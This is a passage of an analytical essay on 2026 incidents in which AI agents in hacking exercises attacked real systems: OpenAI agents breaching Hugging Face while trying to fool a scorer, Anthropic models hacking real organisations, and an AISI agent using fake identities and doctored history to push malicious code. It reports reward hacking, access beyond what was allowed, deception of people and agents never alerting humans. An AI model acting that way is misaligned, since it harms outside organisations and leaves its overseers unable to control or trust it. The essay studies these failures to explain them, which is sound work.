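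Many of the exercises turned out to be impossible. OpenAI says in its technical report that no model has ever solved 198 of the 898, and that these made up 93% of the exercises agents discussed on their message board. An unsolved exercise was therefore about 47 times as likely to be discussed there as a solved one. Agents that OpenAI allowed to reason for longer were also more likely to join the discussions.

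It is less clear how unfamiliar the rest was, because the agents had practised many parts of what they did in July, although not on this scale. OpenAI calls the incident an "outlier scenario" and says the message board took its models outside their typical training distribution. But it also found that agents had been leaving each other notes during training since May, and that the main model in the attack had trained during that period. In late June, staff traced a security alert to agents using an improvised message board, and those on call advised that the run did not need to stop. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several such signs that the company failed to act on, which is the kind of passivity Kendiukhov worries about.

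The agents kept much of their skill. They divided the work among themselves, reproduced each other's results and set up digital signatures so that an agent could prove which messages it had written. Wijk and colleagues think the group reached several milestones that no agent of similar ability could have reached alone.

Within hours, the agents had worked out how to calculate the right flag for any exercise. But they wrongly assumed that the scorer would check the record of their actions and fail them for not using the specified flaw, an idea they took from the paper that introduced the exercises. OpenAI's version had no such check, so they could have submitted the calculated flag and received full marks. Instead, they spent days looking for ways to fool the check, and that search led to the attack on Hugging Face. Their poor judgement was a capability failure that made the harm worse, because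 they were otherwise capable enough to act on their mistake.

That mistake was about the scorer, but the agents do not seem to have been confused about what the exercise allowed. In July, Fortune (2026) suggested that the models may not have considered their work cheating. Wijk and colleagues later found that agents often called the attack out of scope in their written reasoning, and found none that decided it was an intended part of the task. However, they checked only 10 to 30 records for this.

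### What the agents were after

Wijk and colleagues used AI tools to sort the reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack at its busiest time. For about 60, the main aim was to understand or reach the scorer, and for about 30 it was to get solutions or records of other agents' attempts. OpenAI emphasizes the solutions more, writing that the agents "looked to cheat by finding the solutions online". In both accounts, the agents tried to pass by a route that OpenAI did not intend, so both fit reward hacking.

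The training history supports this too. OpenAI had accidentally rewarded its agents for breaking rules, much as Shen did on purpose. It found cases in training where an agent was rewarded after copying a hidden reference answer, or after giving itself access it should not have had in order to finish a task. Such behaviour became more common over the training runs it examined.

The agents' wish to pass their own exercises doesn't explain everything they did. Some ran experiments that would probably make them fail, so that others could learn about the scorer. Many of these volunteers thought their score was already lost, and one reasoned, "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational." But agents also shared discoveries that didn't help with their own exercises, and Wijk and colleagues noticed no free-riding.

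OpenAI thinks the agents' habit of helping each other cheat grew out of training that rewarded them for cooperating through an official tool. If so, the habit began as goal misgeneralization, because helping other agents was the right behavior in training but here meant helping them cheat. Training then also rewarded cooperation outside the official tool, so misgeneralization and direct reward each explain only part of the habit.

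### What held them back

Safety training affected how the agents behaved, but it seldom stopped them. One agent judged the attack malicious and stayed out. Another refused to restart or delete Hugging Face's machines but kept using access it had no right to. A third vetoed a plan to email a real researcher because that would be social engineering (manipulating people to get access). One agent that went ahead wrote, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." None of the agents alerted a human, and at most six considered it.

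The agents' judgements of right and wrong carried over to the new situation fairly well, as Millidge would predict, but they had little influence on what the agents did.

The set-up seems to have mattered a great deal. In preliminary experiments afterwards, OpenAI gave models the software and instructions that customers get in Codex, its coding agent. The rate at which models broke into systems outside the exercise could then fall to less than 1% of the rate with the sparser instructions used for research models. This is good news about ordinary use, but it suggests that the restraint depends on a familiar set-up or on a plain instruction to stay within bounds. Because both changed together, the experiments don't show which one matters.

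There are other reasons for caution. OpenAI had switched off the filters that block dangerous hacking requests, and about 95% of the agents involved ran on an internal research model that the company says it never intended to release. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the METR account. Wijk and colleagues had to rely on AI agents to read over a thousand very long records, and they say these helpers were often unreliable. The helpers ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack, and often adopted the attackers' point of view uncritically. The account may therefore be too charitable about the attackers' motives.

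### Claude and the missing internet

After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic searched 141,006 of its test runs for cases in which Claude models had reached the internet. Its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes six runs in which models broke into the systems of three organisations. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misunderstanding with an outside testing company had left the connection open.

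The hacking was familiar work and took only basic techniques. The difficulty was a false statement from the people in charge, which the three models handled differently.

An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It later noticed that the machine it had reached had no connection with the exercise, concluded that the machine was real, and stopped. A mistaken belief that the target was part of the exercise explains this run well, because the model stopped the attack once it corrected that belief.

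Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems. Early in the run, it reasoned that doing this on the real internet would be "NOT okay, and surely not the intended solution". It then convinced itself that it was in a simulation, partly because the date was in 2026. A model whose training data end earlier might find any current date odd, so Mythos 5 may have taken an unfamiliar detail as evidence of a simulation. This too was a mistaken belief, though a poorly founded one, and the model never re-examined it. Anthropic says that the lengths the model went to fell short of ideal behaviour regardless of what it believed.

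The belief was also convenient because it let the exercise continue, but we can't tell from the incident whether that influenced the model's reasoning. A model that mistakes a simulation for the real world will probably stop and cause no incident, so only convenient errors come to light. Testers could show a model the same ambiguous evidence when it has a task to finish and when nothing depends on its answer. If it concluded "simulation" more often when it had a task, lack of skill would not fully explain the error.

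A mistaken belief doesn't explain what Opus 4.7 did. In four runs, it attacked a real company whose website shared a name with its fictional target. It eventually recognised in all four that the system was real, but that never made it stop. In two runs, it reasoned that the real company must be part of the exercise. Anthropic says the model assumed this whenever it carried on, but describes such reasoning only for those two runs.

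Anthropic considers the incidents closer to an operational failure than to "a model alignment failure", and it saw no evidence of a model pursuing "a goal of its own". That doesn't rule out goal misgeneralization, which doesn't require such a goal. Opus 4.7 pursued the flag, as the exercise asked, but continued into an unrelated company's database, where the developers would never have wanted it to look. The database presumably couldn't contain the flag, so the model failed at its real task while working competently at something else. This makes Opus 4.7 the best candidate for goal misgeneralization among these cases, although Anthropic doesn't say whether training had rewarded anything similar.

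All the models had their usual safety training and lacked only the extra filters and monitoring. In five of the six runs, the training did not make the model stop. The only model that stopped was the newest. Anthropic finds this mildly encouraging but notes that three separate incidents are not a controlled comparison.

### The maintainer who refused

AISI ran one exercise 122 times with seven models and gave the agents open access to the internet. AISI's *Incident Report* counts 19 unsanctioned actions against real people or organisations, in 10 of the runs. Nine of those 10 runs were among the 43 with Mythos 5 (about 21%), and the other was among the 35 with GPT-5.6 Sol (about 3%). The runs weren't independent, though, because later agents found and reused accounts that an earlier agent had left behind.

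In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project. It created fake identities to pressure the project's maintainer, and when someone challenged it in public, it edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The agent kept up this long, deceptive plan but failed to fool a careful maintainer, who refused the code, and AISI found no resulting harm. The incident is close to the warning shot that titotal hopes for, because AISI has since tightened its controls on internet access. AISI adds that in several cases "the margin between failure and success was narrow".

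AISI says that the agents did all this to complete the exercise. In some runs, faulty instructions led them to believe that no permitted solution existed, a situation similar to the impossible tasks at OpenAI. But agents also broke the rules in some runs where they had everything they needed, so an impossible task can't be the whole explanation.

AISI's analysis so far gives "a mixed picture" of whether the agents knew that they were dealing with real people. The attempt to look harmless doesn't prove that they knew, because an agent that thought it was in a game might do the same.

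It is also debatable how clear the rules were. AISI acknowledged in its technical report that nobody had told the agents what they must not do on the internet, according to the legal news service Out-Law. OpenAI notes that the instructions did name the networks the agents were allowed to attack and several systems that were out of scope. An agent could have worked out that strangers were off-limits, but only by inference. The programmer Simon Willison finds the outcome "entirely unsurprising" because the agents had open internet access and the filters were off.

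Willison is right that AISI's choices made the attacks possible, but AISI had left out explicit prohibitions partly because it wasn't clear that models with alignment training needed them. The runs therefore accidentally tested whether safety training leads models to respect unstated limits, and Mythos 5 quite often didn't respect them.

### Mixed evidence on GPT-6 Astra

Outside evaluators have also tested GPT-6 Astra in simulation. *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, a blog post by the security company Socket, highlights their findings from the system card, OpenAI's report on the model. Astra attempted simulated supply-chain attacks, which try to slip malicious code into software that other people rely on, and created fake identities. It sometimes asked for permission and then went ahead without receiving it.

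OpenAI simulated more than 54,000 of its internal coding tasks and found about half as many serious warning flags for Astra as for GPT-5.6 Sol. It also reports that Astra is much less likely than Sol to take destructive or unauthorised actions in realistic office and browsing tests.

Both sets of results could be right. Office work and coding may be closer to what developers train models to do safely than the outside evaluators' tests were. Models could then behave better in ordinary work and still misbehave in those tests, just as the models that Dubiński and colleagues trained behaved well until a prompt resembled the bad data used to train them.

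It is also unclear how well a model's conduct in a simulation predicts its conduct elsewhere. OpenAI acknowledges that its own results are limited evidence because Astra was aware of being tested. For the same reason, the outside evaluators' findings may overstate how badly the model would behave outside a simulation, since a model that recognised the simulation may have seen no harm in the attacks.

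### Sorting the cases

The table sets the three explanations against each case for which there is enough detail.

| Case | Mistaken belief that the setting was simulated | Reward hacking | Goal misgeneralization |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | Poor fit. Agents often wrote that the attack was out of scope. | Best fit. They wanted a passing score, and training had rewarded similar conduct. | Partial fit. It may explain how the habit of helping other agents began. |
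| Anthropic's research model | Best fit. It stopped when it concluded that the target was real. | Little sign of it. | Little sign of it. |
| Mythos 5 at Anthropic | Good fit, though it reached the belief through weak reasoning. | Possible, if the wish to finish influenced the belief. | Possible, for the same reason. |
| Opus 4.7 at Anthropic | Explains how the attacks began, but not why they continued. | Possible. It depends on what training had rewarded. | Best fit, if training had rewarded only permitted attacks. |
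| AISI's 10 runs | Unresolved. | Plausible. The agents sought the flag by routes that AISI had not intended. | Plausible, if training had not rewarded such routes. |

Nearly every entry outside the first column depends on the model's training history, and only OpenAI has published much of that history. For the other models, an outsider can see that a skilled agent pursued the wrong thing but can't tell whether it learned to do so from a bad reward. The distinction matters because a bad reward needs to be fixed, while a wrong goal learned from correct rewards calls for more varied training.

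### Failures that leave no trace

These incidents can't establish how often agents in unfamiliar situations do harm and how often they fail without doing any. Anthropic found 6 break-ins among 141,006 runs, or about 1 in 23,500, while AISI found unsanctioned actions in about 1 run in 12. The rates differ partly because every agent at AISI had open internet access and because AISI also counted failed attempts.

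Some incidents are also more likely to be discovered than others. The two organisations that Anthropic had managed to contact hadn't noticed the intrusions, and Anthropic found them only because OpenAI's disclosure prompted it to look. An agent that fails at its first step outside the exercise leaves even less evidence. Public cases therefore come disproportionately from situations where the agent stayed competent, and a reader who counted only those would overestimate how well agents perform in unfamiliar situations.

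All of these agents were hacking, which developers train and test heavily, so it isn't surprising that their technical skills still worked. The unfamiliar part was usually what was real, possible or allowed. In that respect the incidents resemble CoinRun, where only the coin's position changed. The agents might have achieved much less if the work had also been unfamiliar.

The Decoder reports that METR has documented dozens more incidents across all the major AI companies and wants companies to log them systematically. The logs could show which kind of failure is more common only if they also included runs in which an agent gave up on an impossible task, or tried to break out and failed. OpenAI has partly answered this question for its own agents, saying that they rarely gave up on any exercise.
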